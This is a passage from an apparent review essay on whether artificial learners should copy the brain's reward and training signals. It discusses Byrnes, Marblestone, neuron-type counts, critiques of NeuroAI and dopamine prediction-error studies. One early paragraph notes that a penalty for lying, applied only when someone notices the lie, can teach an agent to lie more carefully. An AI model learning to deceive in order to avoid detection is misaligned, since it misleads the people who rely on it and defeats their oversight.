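Marblestone and Byrnes describe the brain in similar terms but draw different conclusions. Marblestone suspects that elaborate training signals are a large part of why people learn so much from so little data. Byrnes has written that humans can do many things that language models cannot, such as founding and running an innovative company, but that human reward functions are not the reason. He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for a system far more capable than any human.

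Byrnes expects that even a simple reward function for a capable agent would need to include a drive for curiosity, and perhaps one to pay attention to people and language. These drives would matter most early on, before the agent has learned that exploring is useful and explores for that reason. He thinks that such drives would be fairly easy to program, and that social feelings such as sympathy and guilt are unnecessary for intelligence, since some highly capable people seem to lack them. But these people have many other innate drives, and they grew up among parents and teachers who had the usual social ones. Their example shows that a person can be intelligent without certain drives, but not that a learner could do without most of them.

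Byrnes thinks the reward function matters because it determines what an agent wants. A program that learns the board game Othello becomes good at winning if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two numbers leaves the reward just as simple but makes the program equally good at losing. Writing a reward that makes an agent care about people is much harder. For instance, a penalty for lying applies only when someone notices the lie, so it can also teach the agent to lie more carefully. Byrnes studies the steering subsystem hoping to find out how it makes most people care about others.

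Both claims could be true. A simple reward might be enough for a learner with unlimited experience, while more elaborate signals let it reach the same level sooner. But they imply different experimental results. If Marblestone is right, adding signals like those in the brain should reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Ullman's model, which learned to recognise hands without labelled pictures, is a small success of this kind. If the signals mainly shape motives, adding them would change what the agent tries to do much more than how fast it learns.

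The speed of human learning doesn't show whether richer training signals help, because brains differ from artificial networks in many other ways. Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows whether the brain uses something like backpropagation or how its areas are connected, and that these questions are "all commingled". Comparisons of how long people and machines take to learn to drive have the same problem. A better test would change the training signals while keeping the network and its data the same.

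### Counting kinds of neuron

The most direct evidence that the steering subsystem is elaborate comes from counts of neuron types. Researchers have sorted neurons from the whole mouse brain by which genes are active in them and found thousands of types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, compares the number of types in each region with its number of neurons. The cortex and the cerebellum have the most neurons, but much the same types recur throughout each. The greatest variety is in deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

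Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with two power laws of the form

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵃ

The exponent a is less than 1 in the learning subsystem, where the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and greater than 1 in the steering subsystem, where it grows faster. For example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if a were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if a were 1.2.

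They attribute the difference to what the regions do. A learning region can grow by repeating the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding layers, whereas each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Marblestone told Patel that this might require special cell types, because for two neurons to connect without learning, genes have to mark them in some way, for example with proteins that make them form a synapse when they touch.

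Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem a reward function and argue that it has to be complex because survival is complex. Experiments on rodents support part of this, since stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching or nausea. But they credit Byrnes with inspiring the division into two subsystems, and they thank him for help with the writing and Marblestone for helpful conversations, so their interpretation is not independent support for Byrnes's model. The cell counts do come from other studies.

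### Do larger learners have richer rewards?

The two power laws compare regions of the mouse brain, all from an animal with the same cortex. The steering curve shows that steering regions with more neurons tend to have more types, but it doesn't show how the steering subsystem would change if the cortex were larger. The power laws therefore don't establish that a larger learner needs a richer reward.

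The number of cell types is also a poor measure of how rich a reward is. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, which requires a brainstem circuit to move dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing to keep food out of the airway. They estimate that the steering subsystem controls hundreds of such behaviours. The neurons that control these behaviours add to the count of cell types, but they need not send any training signal to the cortex. Even the neurons that help compute rewards might all contribute to one number, as the millions of parameters in a reward model do. The variety of cell types is therefore better evidence for elaborate rules than for many separate rewards.

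Comparisons between species would be more informative. According to Chen and Macosko, the human cortex became twice as large as the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mainly because the cells that produce its neurons multiplied more. A learning subsystem can evidently grow a great deal without many new types of cell. Byrnes has collected figures for the telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex and the striatum, as a share of the whole brain:

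| Animal | Telencephalon's share of brain volume |
|---|---|
| Frog | 22% |
| Crocodile | 45% |
| Chicken | 51% |
| Some parrots | 77% |
| Chimpanzee | 79% |
| Human | 87% |

The animals that people usually consider more intelligent devote more of their brains to learning. This suggests that a larger learner does not need a proportionally larger steering subsystem. But the steering subsystem could become more elaborate without taking up much space, because some of its cell types have only a few thousand neurons. Chen and Macosko also report that the midbrain has continued to evolve new cell types fairly recently.

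A proper test would use the same method to count the cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem of mice, monkeys and humans, and identify which ones help train the cortex. Even if humans had many more of these, the size of the human cortex would be only one possible explanation. An animal that depends on friends, rivals and teachers may also need more drives than a solitary animal with a cortex of the same size.

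Richer rewards could also have led to larger brains. Patel suggested that human ancestors first became better at learning from one another, which made a large cortex more useful. Someone who can learn to make a spear from an elder does not have to discover how alone. Marblestone leaned towards a similar view, in which the cortex already had much of its potential and new social instincts made a larger one advantageous. Richer rewards and larger brains would then occur together because the rewards direct a large cortex towards things worth learning, not because a large cortex cannot learn without them.

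## The view that the brain is a poor guide to machine learning

Even if the animals with the largest cortices had the richest rewards, engineers might have no reason to build machines the same way. Critics have at least six objections to using the brain as a guide. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for the view they reject, and its 27 authors include Marblestone, Kording and LeCun.

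Part of that case is historical. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on the visual cortex of cats inspired convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors to every part of an image. Research on how animals learn from reward inspired reinforcement learning. The rest of the case is that animals have abilities machines lack. Animals cope with new situations after little experience because much of what they need has already evolved, and engineers could save effort by starting from it. Zador and colleagues propose testing artificial animals against real ones, for example by checking whether an artificial beaver builds dams the same way a living beaver does.

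*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models now solve open problems in mathematics, but no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most AI systems also stop learning after release, and training them takes enormous amounts of energy and data. The review describes these gaps as architectural, and most of its historical examples of borrowing from the brain are network designs, such as convolution and attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. This record supports borrowing network designs more than training signals. Reinforcement learning is the main exception, but temporal-difference learning came before the dopamine recordings that matched it.

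### Aircraft do not flap their wings

According to Zador and colleagues, sceptics usually say that "engineers don't study birds to build better planes". The argument is that different mechanisms can perform the same function, just as a spring and a quartz crystal can both keep time. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing such a system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

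Learning to predict reward can be described at all three levels. The problem is to estimate the return, temporal-difference learning is one procedure for solving it, and dopamine neurons may be some of the parts that carry out that procedure in the brain. AlphaZero learned to play superb chess using a different procedure, which does not use the step-by-step errors that dopamine neurons appear to signal.

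Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, argues that copying the brain could even hold machines back. Similarity to people is a useful guide while machines are worse than people, but a machine that had to process information as people do might never surpass them. His example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A human would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move, and AlphaGo won the game.

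Move 37 is a good argument against training a machine only to imitate people. It is much weaker evidence about the brain's training signals, because success meant winning for both AlphaGo and Lee, even though they found different moves.

Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. Their deeper objection is that aircraft designers and AI researchers have different goals. Aircraft designers do not want a machine that can fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch, though they would be wise to study birds closely if they did. AI researchers do want machines with the abilities of people and animals, so they should study how people and animals achieve them.

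This is a good reason to study brains, but it doesn't show which parts of the brain's solution a machine needs. An airliner needs lift, as a pigeon does, but it doesn't need feathers. Separate rewards for food, safety and company could be something machines also need, like lift, or something only animals need, like feathers, and we can't determine which by analogy.

The objection is strongest against copying the brain's network designs and its way of delivering error signals, because these are parts of how a system solves a problem. A reward function helps define the problem. For example, swapping the rewards for winning and losing at Othello trains a program to lose.

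### Brains have limits that machines escape

Some of the brain's training signals may be ways of coping with limits on energy, genome size and learning time, and a machine without those limits would not need those signals. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. *NeuroAI and Beyond* puts the electricity needed to train a leading language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to power a brain for about 285,000 years. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in a genome, and the brain has to do its learning in one lifetime.

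The brain might broadcast one dopamine signal to a great many synapses because sending each a separate signal would take too much energy. Neurons use a lot of energy for each electrical pulse, and those in the cortex typically fire less than once a second. A computer can calculate a separate correction for every weight, so its designer has no reason to copy the broadcast.

Another limit is that the genome cannot pass on parents' synapses, so every child needs a signal such as pain to learn about hot stoves. Engineers, however, can copy a trained network's weights. Once one robot has learned to avoid hot stoves, its copies avoid them too, even without the signal that taught the first one.

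Having only one lifetime to learn in matters most when mistakes are dangerous. An animal killed by a fall from a cliff can't learn from it, so an innate fear of heights is very valuable. A simulated agent can fall ten thousand times and learn from a reward of −1 for each fall.

These limits apply again when a machine leaves the simulator. *NeuroAI and Beyond* points out that a robot has to act in real time on incomplete information, that its errors have physical consequences, and that it cannot start over. If a robot's hand cost $10,000 and the robot had to break a thousand hands to learn how hard it can grip, the training would cost $10 million in hands alone. A sensor that measured the force on its fingers could warn it on every attempt, before anything broke.

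The review recommends sensors of this kind for force, pressure and temperature, and compares them to pain. But it proposes using them to trigger withdrawal reflexes. With only a reflex, a robot would pull its hand back from a hot stove every time but might never learn to stop reaching for it. The sensor supplies a training signal only if its reading also changes what the robot does next time.

The argument about limits therefore depends on how freely a system can learn by trial and error. It is convincing for board games and mathematics, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences, but not for a surgical robot. Limited energy mainly affects the design of networks and chips, while a short lifetime and a small genome could explain why animals have so many innate rewards.

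### Evolution had other aims

Animals have their reward signals because ancestors with those signals left more descendants. Designers of machine learning systems have other goals, and a signal that served reproduction may work badly for them. It may even stop serving reproduction when the environment changes.

Suppose a fruit has a sweetness of 6 and a food value of 6, and a leaf scores 1 on both. An animal that gets its reward from sweetness will correctly prefer the fruit. If someone offers it a soft drink with a sweetness of 9 and a food value of 1, the same reward makes it choose the drink. A designer who copied the taste for sweetness would copy this mistake too. Copying other drives may be worse. A desire for status could have helped human ancestors find mates and allies, but few people would want an AI system that competed with them for status.

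Evidence in *NeuroAI and Beyond* also supports this objection, although the review uses it for another purpose. A fly's visual system suits the patterns of motion that its own flight produces, and an owl's hearing suits the shape of its head. The review concludes that engineers should design a robot's body and its controller together. The same facts also imply that a signal that evolved for one body may be wrong for another.

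Defenders can answer that very different aims often require the same intermediate steps. Avoiding injury, exploring and learning from others help an animal reproduce, and would also help a robot wash dishes. The review suggests that machines may need internal goals like those of toddlers, who seek comfort and learn to avoid sharp corners, to learn in complex surroundings without exhaustive training data. If worms, fish and monkeys share a signal, it is unlikely to depend closely on any one way of life.

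A designer could also copy only some signals, such as sympathy but not envy. This is harder than it sounds because drives may keep each other in check, as when fear keeps a curious child out of traffic.

This objection applies almost entirely to rewards. The layout of the visual cortex, or a rule for strengthening synapses, can be as useful for a designer's goals as it was for survival and reproduction.

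### Neuroscientists may not understand the brain well enough

A designer can copy the brain's training signal only if neuroscientists have identified it correctly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip has 3,510 transistors, and a close relative of it ran the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped every connection, so it could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it.

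They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few hundred transistors were necessary for some games and not for others. These transistors did simple jobs, such as adding numbers, that only some games needed when they started, but a careless experimenter could have concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

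Jonas and Kording then compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest point drawn on the screen, much as neuroscientists compare a neuron's activity with what an animal sees. Some transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. They knew that the transistors they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness.

Other methods found facts about the chip, but not the important ones. The average activity of small regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A test of whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and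 the signal for reading and writing memory, but nobody could have used these findings to work out how the chip processes instructions.

An analysis of the chip's wiring sorted its transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. The counts of neuron types in the steering subsystem are less open to this error, because they come from gene activity and not from wiring.

The same worry applies to training signals, because a neuron whose activity follows reward could resemble the transistors whose activity followed brightness. The neuron might compute a reward prediction error, receive one from elsewhere, or respond to something that usually happens at the same time as the reward, such as the animal's movement.

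The study has limits, several of which Jonas and Kording point out. Brains differ from chips in many ways, the games were only started, not played, and removing transistors might have been more revealing if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The most important limit for the question of rewards is that the chip does not learn, so there was no training signal to find. In a closer test, the designers of an artificial agent would keep its reward function secret, and neuroscientists would try to recover it from recordings.

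Jonas and Kording also suggest a reply, which is that if someone could guess the right structure, testing the guess would be reasonably easy. Temporal-difference learning gave researchers such a guess about dopamine, with precise predictions of when the neurons should fire. Better tools also make testing easier. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, researchers have mapped the fruit fly's brain, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and can use light to control chosen types of cell. An experimenter can switch on a supposed teaching signal and see whether the animal learns from it. According to the same review, though, a wiring map does not explain behaviour by itself.

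Kording evidently thinks neuroscience can be useful to engineers, since he also co-wrote the 2023 case for learning from brains. He and Jonas recommend using chips to develop better methods for neuroscience. Still, the immaturity of neuroscience is a more serious problem for training signals than for network designs, because a microscope can show which cells connect, while a training signal becomes visible only through the changes it causes later.

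### Researchers may see the resemblances they look for

Researchers can also study the brain's training signals by training an artificial network and checking whether it comes to resemble the brain. If it does, the brain may have a similar loss function. Critics reply that researchers often notice such resemblances after the fact and pay less attention to the differences.

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that a network's good predictions do not show that it works as the brain does. They are criticizing networks that classify photographs. Many researchers call these networks the best models of human vision because they classify images more accurately than other models and best predict both the mistakes people make and activity in the brain. In ordinary photographs, however, different features occur together. Whatever has the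 shape of a cat, for instance, also has a cat's fur, so a network that relies on fur and a brain that relies on shape will agree about nearly all of them. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to show them something like a cat with the skin of an elephant.

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that the mismatch is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. This counts against the expectation that better AI will confirm theories of the brain. But they propose to fix the mismatch with better data and learning algorithms, which suggests that the fault lies in how researchers train the networks. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, similarly want tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, which include understanding a scene and preparing a skilled action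 but not sorting photographs into a thousand categories.

Others defended the networks more directly. A group that included Martin Schrimpf complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model and avoided the public benchmarks for comparing models with brains. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. On this view, if a network trained with one loss function fails, a network trained with another might still do better. Bowers and colleagues agreed that such networks will have a role in explaining vision, but still disputed how to judge whether a network and a brain correspond.

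A case from navigation tests the inference to training signals more directly. Rats have grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. These cells help the rat track its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Several groups trained networks to do path integration and found units that looked like grid cells, which suggested that this one task might explain why the brain has them.

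In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained networks with many different settings. Nearly all the networks learned the task, but they almost never developed grid-like units unless the researchers chose the training targets in a particular way.

The targets were the activities of simulated place cells, which respond when the animal is near one location. If a cell's response is a simple bump that fades with distance, grids do not usually appear. If a ring of suppression surrounds the bump, they can. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why:

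1. A bump inside a ring makes the targets vary mostly at one spatial scale, which depends on the width of the ring.
2. A network that has to summarise the targets efficiently concentrates on that scale, so its units respond at regular intervals across the floor.
3. If the units cannot have negative activity, as real neurons cannot, a hexagonal pattern summarises the targets better than a square one.

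The designers had therefore built the grid's spacing into the training signal, perhaps without realising it. The firing fields of real place cells look more like simple bumps.

Defenders of the networks published a rebuttal. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the result's dependence on careful settings a decisive objection, since the brain could have those settings, but they see the unrealistic targets as a more serious problem. They also note that when a model only has to summarise such targets, without path integration, its grids point in two directions 30 degrees apart, which experimenters do not see in animals.

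However, they conclude that the right combination of aims explains most of the pattern. A model needs to do path integration, represent position precisely, and keep its activity low and never negative. It fails to produce families of cells with the same grid shifted to different positions if it doesn't do path integration, and it fails to produce several grids of different sizes if the measure of precision isn't demanding enough. This is the best reply to the charge of selective resemblance, because researchers can change one part of the training signal at a time and see which brain-like features disappear from the model. Some features remain unexplained, such as the cells that respond to both position and direction.

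People can also cite facts about the brain selectively. For example, supporters of a single reward point to dopamine, while supporters of many rewards point to the hypothalamus. The match between dopamine and temporal-difference learning is less open to suspicion than the early grid-cell results, because the learning method was developed before the match was found.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argues from the history of AI that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the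 human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once programmed systems to search for edges and simple shapes, but later switched to networks that learn what to look for.

Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but argues that it complicates methods, takes up researchers' time, and eventually limits progress. He concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", and that designers should build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

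The same could happen with elaborate rewards. A chess program that gets extra points for keeping its king safe will probably improve faster at first than one that learns only from the results of games. Later, the bonus could make it avoid a risky move that wins. A rule that picks out probable hands, like the one in Ullman's model, may be useful only until networks have enough video to find hands without it.

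Some training signals are easier to reconcile with Sutton's lesson. A reward for finding things the system cannot yet predict builds in no knowledge of particular things such as hands or kings, and it helps the system make discoveries, which is what Sutton wants. His essay also criticizes people's ideas about their own thinking, whereas neuroscientists measure what brains do. His example from vision only partly supports his argument, because the successful networks kept convolution, which came from research on cats.

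The lesson also holds only if extra computation can replace whatever the designer leaves out. A faster computer can play more games of chess, but it cannot speed up a drug trial, so a system that learns from trial results may need built-in knowledge for a long time. A good simulator would remove this difficulty, but building one requires first finding out how patients respond. *NeuroAI and Beyond* claims more broadly that more computation alone is unlikely to close the gaps it describes. Such forecasts deserve some caution. In 2023, Zador and colleagues wrote that language models struggled with many basic aspects of causal reasoning, and three years later *NeuroAI and Beyond* credited language models with solving open problems in mathematics.

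A computer could also search for the reward function, as evolution did. This would fit Sutton's advice that our methods should do the searching, and it might still produce an elaborate reward. But testing each candidate requires training an agent. If training took one day per agent, one computer would need about 27 years to test 10,000 candidates.

The more knowledge of the world a designer builds into a network design or training signal, the more the bitter lesson applies to it.

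### Why people learn to drive so quickly

A popular comparison seems to show that the brain has a great advantage over machines. A person can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, whereas dozens of experts spent some 15 years and five billion dollars teaching cars to drive themselves. If human rewards explained this advantage, engineers would have a strong motive to copy them.

But the comparison is between the time one person needs to learn to drive and the time needed to invent a machine that can learn. The 15 years include developing sensors, maps and software, while the 30 hours leave out the evolution of eyes and hands. Once one car can drive, its makers can copy the software into another car, which needs no practice.

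The learner driver also has years of relevant experience. Someone who starts at 17 and has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 99,000 hours to learn how objects move, what people tend to do and, from the passenger seat, how traffic works. Driving lessons add 0.03 per cent to this. Roads also make learning easier for people, because engineers have spent more than a century adapting lanes, signs and signals to human eyes and habits. If roads had been built for machines, with a radio beacon at every junction, people might seem to learn to drive more slowly than machines do.

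Reward may still play a part. Learner drivers are afraid of crashing before they have ever crashed, and their instructors' reactions tell them when they have come too close to another car. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to vary it separately from the other differences:

| Possible cause | What the person has | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Eyes, reflexes and a brain that evolved for moving around | Train one network from random weights and another from an evolved starting point |
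| Childhood | About 99,000 waking hours of experience | Train the same network with and without years of video and general practice |
| Roads | Signs and markings made for people | Test trained people and machines on a track with no signs or markings |
| Reward | Fear, pain and other people's reactions | Keep the network, its experience and the roads the same, and change only the reward |

Even the last comparison could turn out differently for different learners. Suppose a beginner has a near miss every 100 kilometres and a crash every 100,000. Over 100,000 kilometres, a reward that penalises only crashes gives it one penalty, and a reward that also penalises near misses gives it about a thousand more. This could make an enormous difference to a network that starts from nothing. A network that has already watched years of traffic may be able to predict that a near miss could have ended in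 a crash. If so, its value estimate falls whenever another car comes too close, and it gets an error to learn from without the extra penalty.

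## Whether the brain's own teaching signals are scalar

Supporters of a scalar reward often point to dopamine. In the classic account, dopamine neurons all send the same reward prediction error to large parts of the brain. Neuroscientists have since recorded from many more of these neurons, in more complicated tasks, and found that they differ greatly.

These differences do not by themselves show that the brain uses a vector reward. Suppose that two dopamine neurons respond differently when an animal finds a berry. This could happen for at least three reasons:

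1. The animal has several rewards. One neuron signals an error about food and the other an error about water.
2. The animal has one reward but makes several predictions about it. One neuron compares the berry with a cautious prediction and the other with a hopeful one.
3. The animal has one reward and one prediction, but each neuron receives only part of the prediction. One gets the part based on the look of the bush and the other gets the part based on its smell. Their errors add up to the full error.

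Only the first of these is a vector reward. The other two would give the brain a richer training signal by providing more separate errors, but Sutton could accept both without giving up his view.

An experimenter could test for separate rewards by letting an animal expect food and then giving it water that it wants just as much. If food and water count toward a single reward, the neurons should respond as if the food had arrived. If the rewards are separate, the swap should cause a negative error for food and a positive one for water. Many of the best-known recordings come from animals working for only one kind of reward, so they could not have revealed separate rewards.

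### One error for the whole brain

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the classic account in 1997, using recordings from macaques. As the monkeys learned to expect juice after a visual cue, the neurons' bursts moved from the juice to the cue. If the juice then did not arrive, the neurons fired less than usual, as *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes. Temporal-difference learning predicts both results.

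The anatomy also seemed to suit a single signal. The brain has relatively few dopamine neurons, and each one branches through about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, a region that helps to select actions. The dopamine diffuses beyond the synapses that released it. In addition, an animal choosing between food and water needs a common scale to compare them, and a prediction error on that scale is a single number.

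Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning, which recordings alone cannot establish. They used an effect called blocking, in which a rat that already knows a light predicts food learns little about a tone added to the light, because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking by stimulating dopamine neurons with light delivered to the brain. The rats then learned about the added cue, as if the reward had been better than expected. Switching dopamine neurons off had the opposite effect, mimicking a disappointing reward.

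However, the neurons were never completely uniform. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons in the 1997 experiments behaved as the theory predicts. Schultz himself, in *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013), described the signal as uniform in its timing "but heterogeneous in many other aspects". *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a more recent study of rats, found that only 13 of 44 neurons responded significantly to an unexpected reward and only 7 to a missing one, although the group as a whole showed both effects. The test compared just five early trials with five late ones, so it could easily have missed weak responses in single neurons. Still, the prediction error is much easier to detect in the average than in individual neurons.

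### Three hundred neurons in a virtual maze

*Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 303 neurons in 20 mice as they ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. White towers appeared briefly on the left and right of the maze's stem, and at the end the mouse got water if it turned towards the side with more towers. The researchers used a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active, and watched through a lens implanted above the ventral tegmental area (VTA), where many dopamine neurons lie.

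| What the neurons responded to | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Getting water or not at the end | 77% |
| Speed, acceleration or direction of view | 45% |
| Whether the previous trial had brought water | 31% |
| Position in the maze | 30% |
| The towers | 25% |
| Whether the mouse would choose correctly | 23% |

While the mouse was running, neurons that responded to the same thing could respond in opposite ways. For example, some became more active as the mouse approached the end of the stem, and others became less active. At the end of the run, most neurons responded more to water than to its absence. Engelhard and colleagues sorted the neurons into five groups. Each group responded mainly to one thing during the run, but all five contained neurons that responded to the reward.

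This experiment showed that dopamine neurons do not all send the same signal all the time. It does not support a vector reward, because water was the only reward, most neurons responded to it, and position and speed are not rewards. The neurons also had more in common than the table shows. The mouse's behaviour and the events in the maze explained about 26 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, and adding the activity of the other neurons recorded at the same time raised this to 51 per cent.

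It is less clear whether neurons with similar responses lie close together, which would make it easier for the brain to keep different signals separate. Engelhard and colleagues found that neighbouring neurons were more likely to belong to the same group. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* reports almost identical responses in two midbrain regions, with no sign of grouping within either. But that comparison used only 27 neurons from one region and 25 from the other, in a simpler task.

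### One error divided among its features

Nathaniel Daw, who worked on the maze experiment, had expected the standard theory to explain the results. When it did not, he and his colleagues looked for a version that would, as The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* recounts. In the feature-specific model that they published in 2024, the brain predicts reward by adding up contributions from many features of the situation, such as the mouse's position or the number of towers so far. Each dopamine neuron receives mainly one of these contributions. Its error is

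its share of the reward + the value its feature will add a moment later − the value its feature adds now

with the later value slightly discounted. Suppose there are only two neurons, one for position and one for towers, and ignore the discount. A new tower on the side that is already ahead raises the towers' contribution from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves the position's contribution unchanged. Just before the end, each feature contributes 0.4. The water is worth 1, so each neuron's share is 0.5.

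| Event | Error of the position neuron | Error of the tower neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tower appears on the side that is ahead | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The mouse gets water | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The mouse gets no water | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The neurons respond differently during the run and similarly at the end, as in the recordings. The last column is the ordinary reward prediction error, which explains why averages over many neurons fit the old theory so well.

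The model also predicts that the neurons will respond more strongly to a tower on the side that is ahead, because that tower makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly and get water, whereas a tower on the other side makes this less likely. Daw and his colleagues tested this on recordings they already had, and the neurons did respond much more strongly to towers on the side that was ahead. Neurons that merely detected towers would respond to both sides alike, so this is good evidence that the responses include a prediction about reward.

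The model's main weakness is that nobody knows which features a mouse's brain uses. The researchers took theirs from an artificial network with 64 feature units, trained on the same maze. Some of the model's errors followed the pattern on the virtual walls, which repeated every 43 centimetres and had nothing to do with the reward. Real neurons may respond to the pattern too, but the original experiment could not test this. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist with a competing theory, told The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively.

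*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* offers some further support. It found a response to visual features in the dopamine neurons that project to a part of the striatum with input from the visual cortex. However, the response could also come from the superior colliculus in the brainstem.

Every neuron in the feature-specific model gets a share of the same reward, so Hamidi and Deacon are mistaken to cite the model as evidence against scalar reward. If the dopamine from all the neurons mixes in the striatum, the animal learns exactly as it would from a single error. If it stays partly separate, each part of the striatum learns from its own features, which may speed up learning in some situations. Either way, the model is an example of the third explanation, with one reward and one prediction divided among many neurons.

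### Several predictions about one reward

An ordinary value function estimates only the average return. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that dopamine neurons together learn how likely each possible reward is. They took the idea from a machine-learning method that does the same.

The brain could achieve this if some neurons' predictions changed more after good surprises and others' changed more after bad ones. Suppose that a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 10. A prediction settles at the point where its upward and downward steps balance:

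| Prediction | Size of step up and down for the same error | Settles at | Error if the reward is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Neutral | 1 and 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Hopeful | 3 and 1 | 8 | −1 |

For example, the hopeful prediction of 8 is 2 too low when the reward is 10 and 6 too high when it is 2. It moves three times as far per unit of error when adjusting upward, so the two corrections cancel out. If the reward were always 6, all three predictions would settle at 6. The gap between them therefore contains information about risk that the average leaves out.

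The theory predicts that a reward of 7 will make some neurons fire more and others less. In recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice, Dabney and colleagues found that different neurons switched from firing less to firing more at different reward sizes. Researchers had previously recognised less variety. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, describes the error response as varying across neurons "in only a single scalar parameter". If that parameter is the strength of the response, all neurons should switch at the same reward size.

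Different switching points do not prove the theory, though, because the feature-specific model can also produce them. If the two maze neurons had predictions of 0.3 and 0.5 just before the end, the first would switch at a total reward of 0.6 and the second at a total reward of 1. The distributional theory also predicts that neurons with high switching points respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones. Dabney and colleagues report this pattern, which is harder to explain by differences in input alone.

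*A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning* (Tano, Dayan and Pouget, 2020) raised a different objection. In earlier versions of the theory, a neuron needs information about other neurons' predictions to compute its own error, and it is hard to see how real neurons would get it. The paper proposed a code in which each neuron needs only its own prediction. The neurons differ in their sensitivity to reward size, how steeply they discount delayed rewards, and how far ahead they predict.

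Neurons with different discount rates let an animal work out when a reward will come. A neuron with a discount rate of 0.9 predicts 8.1 both for a reward of 9 one step away and for a reward of 10 two steps away. A second neuron with a rate of 0.5 predicts 4.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the two predictions together distinguish the cases. In 2025, groups led by Paul Masset and Margarida Sousa reported that dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates. Sousa's group found that the neurons also differ in how they respond to reward size.

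All these findings fit the second explanation. An animal that keeps several predictions can adapt faster when its circumstances change, for instance by ignoring distant rewards when it is in danger. Vamplew and colleagues claim a similar advantage for vector rewards, but here the animal's predictions are all about one reward.

### Errors that are not about reward

Some dopamine neurons also respond when an outcome is different but no better. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from the ventral tegmental area of rats while changing the number of drops in a reward or its flavour. The neurons briefly fired more for both extra drops and a new flavour.

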